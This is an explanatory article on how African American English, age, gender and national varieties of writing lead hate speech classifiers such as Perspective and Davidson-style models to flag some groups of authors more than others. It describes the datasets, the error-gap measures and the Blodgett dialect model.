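# How dialect and writing style cause hate speech classifiers to treat groups of authors unequally

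## How hate speech classifiers work and how unequal errors are measured

A hate speech classifier is a program that reads a post and predicts whether it is hateful, abusive, offensive or none of these. Websites use classifiers to decide which posts to remove or send to a human moderator, because people write far more than moderators can read. Classifiers' mistakes affect some groups of writers more than others. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Perspective, a free Google tool that rates how toxic a comment is. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English (AAE), scored 95%. AAE is a dialect of American English used by many African Americans and some other people. Similarly, "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while an AAE greeting containing a reclaimed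 slur (an insult that members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility) scored 90%. AAE speakers understand both high-scoring phrases as harmless.

Nobody can reliably reproduce a Perspective score from 2019, because Google's Jigsaw unit, which runs the service, repeatedly retrained the model without giving users fixed versions to cite (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye Perspective API*). Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The first pair is still a useful introduction to the subject, because its two sentences report the same event and neither insults anyone.

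### Dialect, sociolect and writing style

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, shared by a region or community. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), a test of one public toxicity model, gives "She at the library studying" and "I ain't bothering nobody" as examples of African American English (AAE). The missing "is" and the double negative follow rules of the dialect, though a reader who knows only standard English may mistake them for errors.

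A sociolect is a language variety tied to a social group, such as an age group or class, rather than to a region. Teenage slang is an example. Writing style is a looser term for a person's habits in spelling, punctuation, emoji use and swearing. Most classifiers receive only the text, so dialect, sociolect and style all reach them as words and spellings that are more common among some authors than others.

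### Hate speech, offensive language, abuse and toxicity

Researchers define hate speech in different ways. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) uses a typical definition: language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. Offensive language is a broader category that includes swearing and rudeness not aimed at a group. The paper's dataset separates the two because people quote rap lyrics and use crude words with friends without hating anyone.

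Abusive language is harder to define. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, distinguishes it from offensive language by its strong element of intent to hurt, which offensive language need not have. Many datasets don't make this distinction. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, for example, defines "abusive and offensive language" as one category that includes swearing, name-calling and profanity.

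Perspective scores comments for toxicity. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), a study from Jigsaw, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make the reader leave a discussion. This definition depends on a comment's effect on readers, which varies from one reader to another. A comment can also meet the definition without being hate speech, so a high Perspective score does not by itself show that a comment is hate speech.

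The choice of category affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a classifier labels a friendly tweet containing a swear word "offensive". A site that hides everything offensive would hide the tweet, but the label wouldn't affect the author on a site that removes only hate speech.

### Building a classifier

Building a hate speech classifier usually involves collecting posts, having people label them, training a model on the labels, and choosing a rule that turns the model's output into a decision. Two Twitter datasets used heavily in research on dialect illustrate these steps.

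Abuse is rare on Twitter, so a random sample of tweets would contain few examples to learn from. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the label. To build what is now known as the Davidson 2017 dataset, Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They downloaded the full timelines of the 33,458 users they found, then drew about 25,000 tweets at random from those that contained a listed term. Founta and colleagues started with 32 million tweets from eleven days in 2017 and mixed a random sample with a "boosted" sample of tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. Their original plan was for 80,000 tweets, an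 eighth of them boosted. Both methods use word lists to find abuse, though only Davidson's selects every tweet this way. Word lists can overrepresent the vocabulary of particular groups in a dataset.

Annotators then label the posts that a classifier will learn from. Both teams hired annotators through CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. At least three workers judged each tweet in the Davidson 2017 dataset, and the majority decided the label. Workers were told that a word, however offensive, did not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

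Founta and colleagues collected five judgments per tweet. In a pilot with seven labels, workers kept confusing "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive", so the team merged those into "abusive" and dropped "cyberbullying", which workers seldom chose. "Abusive" in the Founta 2018 dataset therefore covers much of what "offensive" covers in Davidson's. In the final round, at least four of the five annotators agreed on 55.9% of tweets. Of the annotators, 48% came from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, which may matter when the tweets are in an American dialect.

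The released datasets differ in size from the ones in the original papers. Davidson's is smaller by 19 tweets, while Founta's is about a quarter larger, because the team added tweets before releasing it. Sap and colleagues give these counts:

| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | Hate speech | 1,430 | 5.8% |
| | Offensive | 19,190 | 77.4% |
| | Neither | 4,163 | 16.8% |
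| | Total | 24,783 | |
| Founta 2018 | Hateful | 4,965 | 5.0% |
| | Abusive | 27,150 | 27.2% |
| | Spam | 14,030 | 14.0% |
| | Normal | 53,851 | 53.9% |
| | Total | 99,996 | |

More than four in five tweets in the Davidson 2017 dataset are hateful or offensive, a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole. A classifier that uses this dataset is therefore trained on few harmless tweets, all of which contain a term from Hatebase.

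During training, a program extracts patterns from the labelled posts. Davidson and colleagues split each tweet into single words, pairs and triples, and gave more weight to pieces that were frequent in the tweet and rare in the rest of the dataset. They added measures of grammar, readability and sentiment. They then fitted a logistic regression, a model that assigns each feature a positive number if tweets with that feature tend to carry a given label and a negative number if they tend not to. For a new tweet, the program adds up the numbers and converts the sum into a probability. Neural networks can also take account of word order, but developers train them on the same kind of labels, so regular mistakes in the labels become patterns for either kind of model to learn.

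The model's overall recall, the share of tweets it put in their correct category, was .90. For hate speech alone it was .61, so the model misclassified almost 40% of the hateful tweets. These errors had little effect on overall recall because hate speech is such a small part of the data. An average over all authors can likewise be high even when the model performs badly for one group of authors.

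Some newer systems skip the training step. A researcher gives a general-purpose language model a post, a definition of hate speech and a request for a label. Researchers still need human labels to measure how often the model is wrong.

In the last step, some classifiers, including Davidson's, pick the label with the highest probability. Others return a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the classifier sets a threshold above which a post counts as toxic. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless posts. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers using Perspective often picked a threshold such as 0.7 ad hoc and did not report it. They also point out that the score did not correspond to how severe a comment was or how many people would object to it, so the 95% in the opening example does not mean that 95 out of 100 readers would find the sentence toxic.

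Ghimire shows that the choice of threshold can determine whether a classifier treats two nearly identical sentences differently. The model in that test, toxic-bert, gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of .68 and the same sentence about a Muslim man a score of .90. With the threshold at .70, only the sentence about the Muslim man is flagged.

### Who wrote the post, and whom it mentions

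Ghimire's pair is an example of identity-term bias, which means wrongly flagging a post because it mentions a group, whoever wrote it. Dixon and colleagues described the problem in an early toxicity model that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score because "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the model had too few harmless uses to learn from. When the team added harmless sentences with the affected terms from Wikipedia articles, false positive rates became more even across terms.

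Dialect bias affects authors because of how they write, whatever their subject. "I saw his ass yesterday" names no group, but its score rises because it contains a phrase that speakers of African American English (AAE) use more than others do. An AAE speaker can therefore be affected even when describing lunch. Identity-term bias depends instead on the groups a text mentions, so it can affect a straight author who defends gay rights in standard English.

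Reclaimed slurs mention a group and also tend to come from its members. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models on 421 sentence templates from *HateCheck* (2020), a suite of test cases for hate speech classifiers, and changed only the group that each sentence named. The gaps between groups in how often harmless sentences were wrongly flagged largely disappeared. Those gaps had appeared in the full suite because it includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Two of the models still missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

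Identity-swap tests are good evidence about how a classifier treats identity terms, but not about how it treats dialect, because replacing "women" with "Muslims" doesn't change a sentence's dialect. A classifier could pass every such test and still flag African American English (AAE) at twice the rate of other English.

### Measuring the gap

Two rates measure a classifier's errors. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that it flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful posts that it misses. An error gap is a difference in either rate between groups of authors. Engineers often aim for equal false positive rates, a standard they call equality of opportunity. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) explains that, under this standard, one group's harmless comments should be no more likely to be removed than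 another's.

Researchers can compute either rate only if they know which posts are truly harmful, and nobody knows this for millions of unlabelled tweets. Many studies therefore report a flagging gap, the difference between groups in the share of all posts flagged, whether or not the flags are correct. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) trained a classifier on the Davidson 2017 dataset and ran it on unlabelled tweets. The classifier marked 17.3% of tweets by likely AAE users as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets by users of white-aligned English (language statistically associated with mostly white US neighbourhoods).

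A flagging gap can exist without an error gap, and vice versa. In a hypothetical example, two groups write 1,000 posts each, of which 100 are harmful in group A and 200 in group B. If the classifier has an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% for both groups, it flags 170 posts from A (80 harmful, 90 harmless) and 240 from B (160 harmful, 80 harmless), a flagging gap of seven percentage points with no error gap. If the FPR for group B is instead 1.25%, the classifier flags 170 posts from each group. The flagging gap disappears, but a harmless post from group A is eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one from group B.

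Reading a flagging gap as an error gap assumes that the groups write harmful posts at about the same rate. Sap and colleagues say they assume the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than another, and add that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms. Ghimire makes a stronger assumption, that all 20,000 tweets in the test are harmless, and lists it among the study's limitations. The study calls its result a false positive rate, but it is a flagging gap.

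Error gaps are measured against annotators' labels, which can be wrong. If annotators mark a harmless African American English tweet as offensive and the classifier repeats their mistake, the tweet counts as a correct flag, and the measured false positive rate is too low.

Researchers also have to sort authors into groups. Both 2019 studies used a statistical model that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues had built in 2016 from geolocated tweets and census data. The model estimates how likely a tweet is to be AAE from the words it contains. In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech Recognition*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) object that grouping authors by their words makes the groups depend on the same text used to test the classifier. They instead estimated age, race and gender from profile photos, which avoids that problem but produces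 some wrong guesses.

With several groups, or several classifiers to compare, a single number is handy. Dixon and colleagues proposed the equality difference, which they summed over identity terms, and Huang and colleagues applied it to groups of authors. For false positives it is

FPED = Σ_d |FPR_d − FPR|

where FPR is the rate for all authors together, FPR_d is the rate for group d, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the overall rate is .10, the rate for younger authors is .14 and the rate for older authors is .06. Then FPED = |.14 − .10| + |.06 − .10| = .04 + .04 = .08. The corresponding sum for false negatives goes by the name FNED. Zero means that every group has the same rate.

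With two groups, FPED equals the difference between their rates, here .14 − .06, because the overall rate always lies between them. FPED adds a term for each group, so a value for ten groups is not comparable with a value for two.

Because FPED adds up absolute differences, it does not show which group is worse off. If the rates were swapped, with older authors at .14 and younger authors at .06, FPED would still be .08. Finding out which group a classifier treats worse requires looking at each group's rate separately.

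A low value also doesn't prove that a classifier is good, since one that flags nothing scores zero. Something similar happened in Huang and colleagues' English tests. A version of BERT, a widely used language model, had an FPED of .012 between age groups, compared with .118 for an older type of neural network. But BERT was barely better than guessing at ranking hateful tweets above harmless ones, while the older network was good at it.

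Researchers who agree on the measures still disagree about what they mean. Sap and colleagues attribute the gaps to annotators who misread dialect, while others suspect the way researchers collect posts or the influence of a few individual words. Researchers also dispute whether the gaps are errors at all, since even a perfect classifier would flag more posts from a group that really did write more offensive ones. Experiments can test whether better training can remove the gaps and how much abuse classifiers would miss as a result. It is less clear that an experiment could settle whether a classifier should consider who wrote a post, and so allow the same words from one author but not from another.

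## How writing varies with race, age, gender and country

A classifier that receives only text can treat groups of authors unequally only if the groups write differently, and they do differ in spelling, vocabulary and grammar. A program can correctly guess a person's gender about nine times in ten from a few thousand words of their writing. A single post reveals much less about its author, and hate speech classifiers usually judge single posts. Huang and colleagues tested how much individual tweets reveal, but most research on the subject pools many posts by each author or from each place.

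### The grammar and spelling of African American English

AAE has verb rules that standard English lacks. Blodgett and O'Connor's *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) quotes a tweet that begins "he woke", meaning "he is politically aware", with the "is" left out. Its other example is "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" The spelling "den" reflects a common AAE pronunciation of "then". "Finna", short for "fixing to", is an auxiliary verb that marks the immediate future. "Af" is internet slang for "as f—", so the tweet mixes dialect with the general style of social media.

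AAE also uses small words before a verb to show how an action unfolds in time. "I be tripping" describes something the writer does habitually, whereas "I'm tripping" describes something happening now. "Gone", often spelled "gon", marks the future, and "done" marks an action as completed.

AAE was mainly spoken for most of its history, so the written sources engineers used to build language software contain little of it. Blodgett and O'Connor ran both of their example tweets through langid.py, a popular program for identifying languages. It classified them as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

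### Finding AAE in 59 million tweets

Twitter doesn't record its users' race. Earlier researchers had found tweets in African American English (AAE) by searching for words they already knew were part of it, which misses AAE tweets without those words. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) started with the locations people tweeted from instead.

Their archive held 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million had coordinates inside a US Census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To concentrate on ordinary conversation, the team removed retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

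For each tweet, the team looked up what share of the block group's residents were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged each share over all of a user's tweets. A user who tweets half the time from an area that is 80% black and half from one that is 20% black gets a black share of 50%. The team treats these averages as a rough proxy for the user and the neighbourhood, because interpreting the black share as the probability that the user is black would require strong assumptions.

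At first they averaged these figures for each word, picked the 100 common words with the highest black average, and selected users who often used those words. This method required arbitrary cut-offs and missed people who only sometimes write AAE.

The final model has four word distributions, one for each census category, and each gives a probability to every word in a vocabulary of 191,873. The model treats a tweet as a mixture of the four distributions, and each word in the tweet as a draw from one of them. The mixture tends to resemble the author's census figures but can vary from tweet to tweet, so the model allows for the same person writing one tweet in AAE and the next in standard English.

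Nobody can observe which distribution a word came from. The program therefore begins with provisional assignments and goes through the corpus word by word, reassigning each one at random. The probability of assigning a word to distribution k is proportional to

[(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β)] × [(N_mk + α·π_uk) / (N_m + α)]

The first bracket measures how common the word is in distribution k. N_wk is the number of times the program currently assigns that word to k in the corpus, and N_k is the total number of words assigned to k. V is the size of the vocabulary, and β is a small constant that keeps the probability above zero for words not yet assigned to k.

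The second bracket measures how well k fits the tweet and its author. N_m is the number of other words in the tweet, N_mk is how many of those the program currently assigns to k, and π_uk is the author's census figure for that category. The constant α weights the census figures, and the team set it to 10.

Suppose a ten-word tweet comes from an author with census figures of 30% black and 60% white. The program has assigned six of the words to the AAE distribution and three to the white-aligned one, and is now reassigning the tenth. The second bracket is (6 + 10 × 0.3) / (9 + 10) = 9/19 for AAE and (3 + 10 × 0.6) / (9 + 10) = 9/19 for white-aligned English. Because these are equal, the assignment probabilities depend only on how common the word is in each distribution. If it is twenty times as common in the AAE distribution, the program is twenty times as likely to assign it to AAE as to white-aligned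 English.

With α set to 10, the census figures count for as much as ten extra words. That is slightly more than the other nine words in the example tweet, which is about average in length. The team considers α inherently difficult to choose because the link between race and AAE is imperfect.

The program made 300 passes through the corpus, and the team averaged the counts from the last 50. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that the program assigns to the AAE distribution. A user's score is the share of words assigned to that distribution across all of the user's tweets.

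An early version of the model with only two distributions, AAE and everything else, grouped Spanish words with AAE. With four distributions, Spanish and other foreign words went into the Asian distribution instead. Users' scores on that distribution correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share of their neighbourhoods, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three. The "Asian" score is therefore a poor guide to how Asian Americans write.

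The team built its two corpora from the remaining, more reliable scores. The AAE-aligned corpus contains 830,000 tweets by users who scored at least 80% for AAE. The white-aligned corpus, built in the same way, contains 7.3 million tweets. Both exclude users whose combined Hispanic and Asian score was 5% or more.

The model can also score new tweets that have no location. For these, it starts by giving the four distributions equal weight, so the result depends only on the words. Huang and colleagues object to grouping authors this way for that reason.

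### Does the model really find AAE?

Blodgett and colleagues checked the results against features of AAE linguists had already described. They began with vocabulary, counting a word as strongly aligned with a group if it was at least twice as likely in that group's distribution as in the others. A dictionary of 627,685 words lacked 79.1% of the strongly AAE-aligned words and 58.2% of the strongly white-aligned ones. Nonstandard words are therefore common on Twitter whoever is writing, but more common in AAE.

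The team then checked 31 spellings that earlier researchers had linked to AAE pronunciation. Thirty were at least as likely in the AAE distribution as elsewhere, and 13 were at least 100 times as likely. "Iont" (I don't) was 931 times as likely, "sumn" (something) 521 times and "sholl" (sure) 1,802 times. Ratios this large mean that other people hardly ever use these spellings, but AAE speakers may not use them often either.

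Some spellings associated with African American English (AAE) don't reflect pronunciation. "Dwn" and "dnt" just shorten "down" and "don't". "Thoe", a spelling of "though", often adds emphasis at the end of a phrase, as in the tweet "Girl Madison outfit THOE". Researchers noticed this use only because the spelling distinguished it from other uses of "though".

For grammar, the team searched both corpora for three constructions:

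| Construction | Meaning | Example | Frequency in AAE-aligned corpus relative to white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | Happens regularly | "I be tripping bruh" | 11.94 times |
| Future "gone" | Will happen | "Then she gon be single Af" | 14.26 times |
| Completive "done" | Has finished happening | "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak" | 8.68 times |

To find habitual "be", they searched for a pronoun followed by "be" or "b" and then a verb. Some standard English sentences also fit this pattern, such as "Should I be going?" These would appear in both corpora and pull the ratio towards 1, so the true ratio for habitual "be" may be higher than 11.94.

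The team also sorted tweets into ten bands by AAE score and sampled 200,000 from each. All three constructions became more common as scores rose, peaked between 0.7 and 0.8, and then declined. The decline may come from length, since tweets in the top band averaged 7.1 words, compared with 9.4 overall, leaving less room for a full construction.

The grammar results are the most convincing because the model doesn't use word order. It learned only which words are common in which neighbourhoods, yet the tweets it scored highly contained grammar that linguists had described independently. This is good evidence about large numbers of tweets but weaker evidence about any single tweet. Blodgett and O'Connor point out that a tweet can score highly because of its author's neighbourhood as well as its words. They hesitate to call the corpora "AAE" and "standard American English", and describe them as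 language correlated with demographics.

The differences are big enough to cause errors in software unrelated to hate speech. Blodgett and colleagues tested SyntaxNet, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. It recovered 80.4% of the grammatical relations they checked in white-aligned tweets but only 64.0% in AAE-aligned ones. Langid.py, a program that identifies the language of a text, classified 13.2% of the AAE-aligned corpus as not English, compared with 7.6% of the white-aligned corpus, although nearly all of these tweets were in English.

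Language identification was least accurate on short tweets. Blodgett and O'Connor compared tweets of similar length and found that Twitter's own language identifier recognised 73.7% of white-aligned tweets of five words or fewer as English, but only 54.0% of AAE-aligned ones. About 42% of AAE-aligned tweets are that short. A research team that keeps only tweets labelled English before hiring annotators could therefore discard a lot of harmless AAE without noticing.

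### Age

The way people write seems to change most when they are young. Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues (2013), in *How Old Do You Think I Am?*, found that most age differences in tweets were among younger users. Both people and software had trouble guessing the ages of older users.

The largest study, *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, used 15.4 million Facebook status updates from 2009 to 2011, written by just under 75,000 volunteers aged 13 to 65. Each volunteer had written at least 1,000 words. The researchers drew words, phrases and topics from the updates themselves instead of starting from lists compiled by psychologists. Their model used these to predict age with an R of .84, so language accounted for about 70% of the variation in age. A model that used only the psychologists' lists reached an R of .65.

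Emoticons, slang, abbreviations such as "idk" (I don't know), and the words "school" and "homework" distinguished users aged 13 to 18. Typical words for users aged 19 to 22 were "semester", "college", "drunk" and "hangover". Users aged 23 to 29 wrote about new jobs and beer, and those over 30 wrote about their families. The use of "I" fell steadily with age, while the use of "we" rose from about age 22.

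Much of this variation comes from subject matter rather than sociolect. A teenager who writes about homework in standard English still uses words typical of teenagers. Differences in tone probably matter more for hate speech detection than differences in topic or sociolect. The study found that words expressing anger were more common among younger users and men, so a classifier that reacts to angry words is likely to flag both groups more often, even when they are angry about something harmless, such as football.

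*Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) reports from earlier work that younger people use more capital letters, slang, acronyms and stretched spellings, as well as shorter words and sentences. The paper also distinguishes chronological age from social age, which depends on life events. For example, a 20-year-old at university may write quite differently from a 20-year-old raising a child.

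The Facebook data contains little evidence about old age. The average volunteer was 23, and the researchers excluded everyone aged 65 or over because the few on the site were unrepresentative. The findings for "older" users are mostly about people in their thirties and forties.

### Gender

The same Facebook model guessed gender correctly for 91.9% of users. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, 2012) reached 88.0% in a similar study of Twitter. It used 9.2 million tweets from 14,464 American users and inferred their gender from first names. Always guessing "male" would have been right for 56% of these users.

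Women used more emoticons, emotion words, stretched spellings ("coooool") and abbreviations such as "lol" and "omg". Men used about 30% more names of people, teams and products. Men also swore more, with 0.69 taboo words per hundred compared with 0.47 for women, though the milder "darn" was a sign of a female author. Words typical of men included "ain't", "bruh" and "brotha", which also occur in AAE.

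The high accuracy of these models can make the differences seem larger than they are. The gap in swearing is about one extra swear word in every 450 words, and Bamman and colleagues say many such gaps would be hard to notice without counting. The models do well because they add up thousands of small clues. The Facebook researchers showed this by repeating their gender analysis on smaller samples. With 50 people, no word or phrase differed significantly between men and women. With 500 people, seven did, and with 50,000, 13,152 did.

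Writing also varies a lot within each gender. Bamman and colleagues sorted users into 20 clusters by vocabulary alone. Most clusters were at least 60% male or female, but several contradicted the overall pattern. Women used more nonstandard words than men on average, but users in the most female cluster, which was 90% women and seemed to consist of older users, used fewer than men did. Users in four mostly male clusters, including ones focused on technology and politics, swore less than the average woman.

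Members of another mostly male cluster used features of AAE, including "finna". They used 11.2 pronounceable nonstandard words per hundred, while men and women overall each used about 3.5. A second cluster with AAE terms was 60% women, and its members swore much less. A study of only gender or only race would miss this difference. Findings about "AAE speakers" as a whole also call for caution, because classifiers may treat a dialect feature differently when it appears alongside swearing.

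What people write about can explain some apparent gender differences. Bamman and colleagues describe a study of blogs in which women seemed to prefer a personal style and men an informational one. The women in the study wrote more diaries, while the men wrote more blogs that linked to other websites. The differences in style disappeared when the researchers compared blogs of the same type. In the Twitter data, women in clusters devoted to sport or politics likewise mentioned names more often than the average man.

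It isn't clear how far these findings apply outside the United States. Steven Coats notes that most research on gender and word frequency in English has used data from English-speaking countries, mainly the US.

### Country

National varieties of a language can differ as much as dialects within a country. A bus is an "autocarro" in Portugal and an "ônibus" in Brazil, as Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues note in *P3B3* (2026). Brazilians favour "você" for "you" where the Portuguese often use "tu", and they tend to put object pronouns before the verb. Spelling differs too. Usage also varies within each country. *ALBA* (2026), a set of test questions for language models, covers expressions particular to the Alentejo, the Azores and other parts of Portugal.

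About 70% of Portuguese speakers are Brazilian. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) explains that most multilingual datasets treat Portuguese as a single variety and contain mostly Brazilian text, which affects the models trained on them. Ferreira and colleagues gave 20 language models everyday questions worded to favour neither variety, and 18 gave answers closer to Brazilian Portuguese. One exception was a model built for European Portuguese. Newer and larger models were more balanced.

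Short posts often contain no sign of which country they come from. Sousa, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches*, asked three linguists to label 300 texts as European Portuguese, Brazilian Portuguese or undetermined. At least one linguist chose "undetermined" for 42% of the social media texts, compared with 4% of the news articles. Social media texts in the collection averaged about 18 words. When the linguists chose a country for a social media text, they almost always agreed. A classifier therefore has no linguistic basis for treating many Brazilian and Portuguese posts differently, and any difference in error rates between the countries must come from the posts that do show their origin.

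Sousa and colleagues also showed that software can easily mistake a country's topics for its language. They trained a simple program to tell the two varieties apart and tested it on texts that translators had put into both. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of cases it finds, was only 46.95%. The program relied on names of people and places, which are the same in both translations, so it often labeled both versions as the same variety. Replacing some of the names and nouns in the training texts with generic placeholders raised the score by about 13 points. Their best model, a version of BERT, scored 77.25% on the same test.

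The same confusion can affect comparisons of hate speech. The Brazilian social media texts in this collection came from a hate speech dataset and from false news stories shared on WhatsApp, while the European ones were tweets from Portugal. A program trained on them could easily learn to treat insults as a sign of Brazilian Portuguese.

English grammar also varies between countries. *Modeling Global Syntactic Variation in English Using Dialect Classification* (Dunn, 2019) compared web pages and tweets from 14 countries. From a large body of English text, Dunn used a program to extract grammatical constructions, including the pattern shared by "He mailed Mary a letter" and "She gave me a hand". Dunn then counted how often these constructions occurred in 1,000-word samples from each country's websites.

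Irish samples contained 18.6% more of the grammatical constructions in the set than average and samples from England 14.0% more, while those from Pakistan and the Philippines contained about 17% fewer. The constructions came from text dominated by countries such as Britain and Ireland, so the set fits their English best and leaves out patterns that are common elsewhere. The lower count for Filipino English therefore doesn't mean that it has less grammar than Irish English. With a second set, extracted by a different method, the gap between the highest and lowest countries was about 10 percentage points instead of 36, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

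Dunn's figures describe places rather than people. A tweet sent from Sydney may come from a visitor, which is one reason Dunn combined an average of 59 tweets into each Twitter sample.

### Switching, borrowing and overlap

None of these patterns is enough to tell which group an individual author belongs to. Many African Americans do not speak AAE, and some people who do are not African American, although Blodgett and colleagues note that its speakers have close ties with particular African American communities. Even strong statistical associations have many exceptions. Completive "done" was 8.68 times as frequent in the AAE-aligned corpus, but the white-aligned corpus has almost nine times as many tweets. If the ratio is per tweet, about half of all the examples came from white-aligned tweets, though some of those may be standard phrases that the search matched by mistake.

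People also change how they write to suit their audience. Nguyen and colleagues set up an online game in which players guessed the age and gender of 200 Dutch Twitter users from 20 to 40 of their tweets. One user wrote "lalaloveya" followed by a heart, and 77% of players guessed that the user was a girl. The user was a 16-year-old boy whose account showed that he talked mostly with female friends, so he may have adapted his style to theirs. For 16% of the 200 users, most players guessed the wrong gender. Players also tended to think older users were younger than they were.

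Bamman and colleagues found the same connection on a larger scale. On average, 58% of the people that women in their data regularly exchanged messages with were also women. The figure was 77% for the tenth of women whose writing was most typically female and 40% for the tenth whose writing was least so. Men showed a similar pattern. The people someone talks to are therefore a better guide to their style than gender alone. This does not prove that people adapt to their friends, since they may instead choose friends who already write as they do.

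AAE speakers also switch styles, and Blodgett and colleagues allowed for this by modeling each tweet as its own mixture of language varieties. Someone may write to a cousin in AAE and to an employer in standard English. A classifier that makes more errors on AAE would be more likely to wrongly flag the message to the cousin, so the same person's risk would vary with the audience. An average for African American authors would understate the risk for those who write mostly in AAE and overstate it for those who seldom do.

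Words also spread from AAE to other speakers. "Brotha" was the only spelling that failed Blodgett and colleagues' test, and they think it has passed into general use. "Woke" is also in general use now. Young people of all races borrow AAE slang, often without the grammar, so a post containing one or two AAE words may well be by a white teenager. Habitual "be" is a better sign of the dialect than a fashionable word, but most short posts don't contain it.

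The effects of age and race are hard to separate, partly because of borrowing and partly because stretched spellings, abbreviations and slang are typical of young people in general as well as of AAE on Twitter. The overlap was greater because Twitter's users were disproportionately black and young. Surveys cited by Bamman and colleagues found that 28% of black internet users were on Twitter in about 2012, roughly twice the rate for men or women overall, and that 26% of internet users aged 18 to 29 were, compared with 4% of those over 65. A classifier that learned to associate informal spelling with abuse could therefore produce error gaps by both race and age, even if it had learned nothing specific to either group.

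## The view that annotators misread dialect

One explanation for the gap is that annotators mislabel tweets written in African American English (AAE). An annotator who doesn't know the dialect mistakes an ordinary phrase for an insult and marks a harmless tweet as offensive. A classifier trained on many such labels then flags other AAE tweets that contain the same words.

Annotators often had little to help them avoid misreading dialect. Those who labelled Perspective's training data saw each comment without any information about its author. Fewer than one in ten of the people who labelled the Founta 2018 dataset were in the United States, so many had probably had little contact with AAE.

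Such mistakes can considerably lower a classifier's measured false positive rate. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmless AAE tweets, and annotators wrongly mark 300 of them offensive. A classifier flags those 300 and another 140 of the remaining 700. Its false positive rate measured against the labels is 140/700, or 20%, but its true rate is 440/1,000, or 44%.

### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues argued for this explanation in 2019. They used Blodgett's dialect model to score each tweet in the Davidson 2017 and Founta 2018 datasets for AAE, then correlated the scores with the labels. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. AAE scores correlated at .42 with the label "offensive" in Davidson's dataset and at .355 with "abusive" in Founta's. The correlations between AAE scores and the labels for harmless tweets were −.414 in Davidson's dataset and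 −.307 in Founta's.

AAE scores correlated mostly with labels for rudeness, not hatred. In Davidson's dataset, they had a very slight negative correlation with "hate speech" (−.057). In Founta's dataset, their correlation with "hateful" was .141, but it fell to .047 when the team left out tweets containing either of two forms of the n-word. The team repeated this check for every word in the vocabulary, and almost all the other correlations held up. The correlation between AAE and "abusive" rose slightly, to .376, without the n-word tweets.

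The team then trained a neural network on about three quarters of each dataset and tested it on tweets left out of training. For each category, the table gives the share of other tweets that the network wrongly put in that category.

| Training data | Wrongly labelled as | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
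| | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta 2018 | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| | Normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The most striking figure, 46.3%, covers every AAE tweet that annotators had not labelled offensive, including any they had labelled hate speech, so it isn't quite a rate for harmless tweets. Across the dataset, hate speech makes up about a quarter of the tweets without the "offensive" label. Calling a hateful tweet merely offensive is also an error, but it doesn't harm an innocent author.

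The Davidson classifier labelled 7.9% of offensive or hateful white-aligned tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1% of those in AAE. The difference was larger for the Founta classifier, although its figures also include spam mislabelled as normal. Moderation that relies on these classifiers may therefore remove harmless posts by AAE speakers while leaving up a larger share of the abuse written in white-aligned English.

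Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The Davidson classifier was correct on 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, probably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive. A classifier that nearly always predicts "offensive" for those tweets will nearly always match the annotators' labels.

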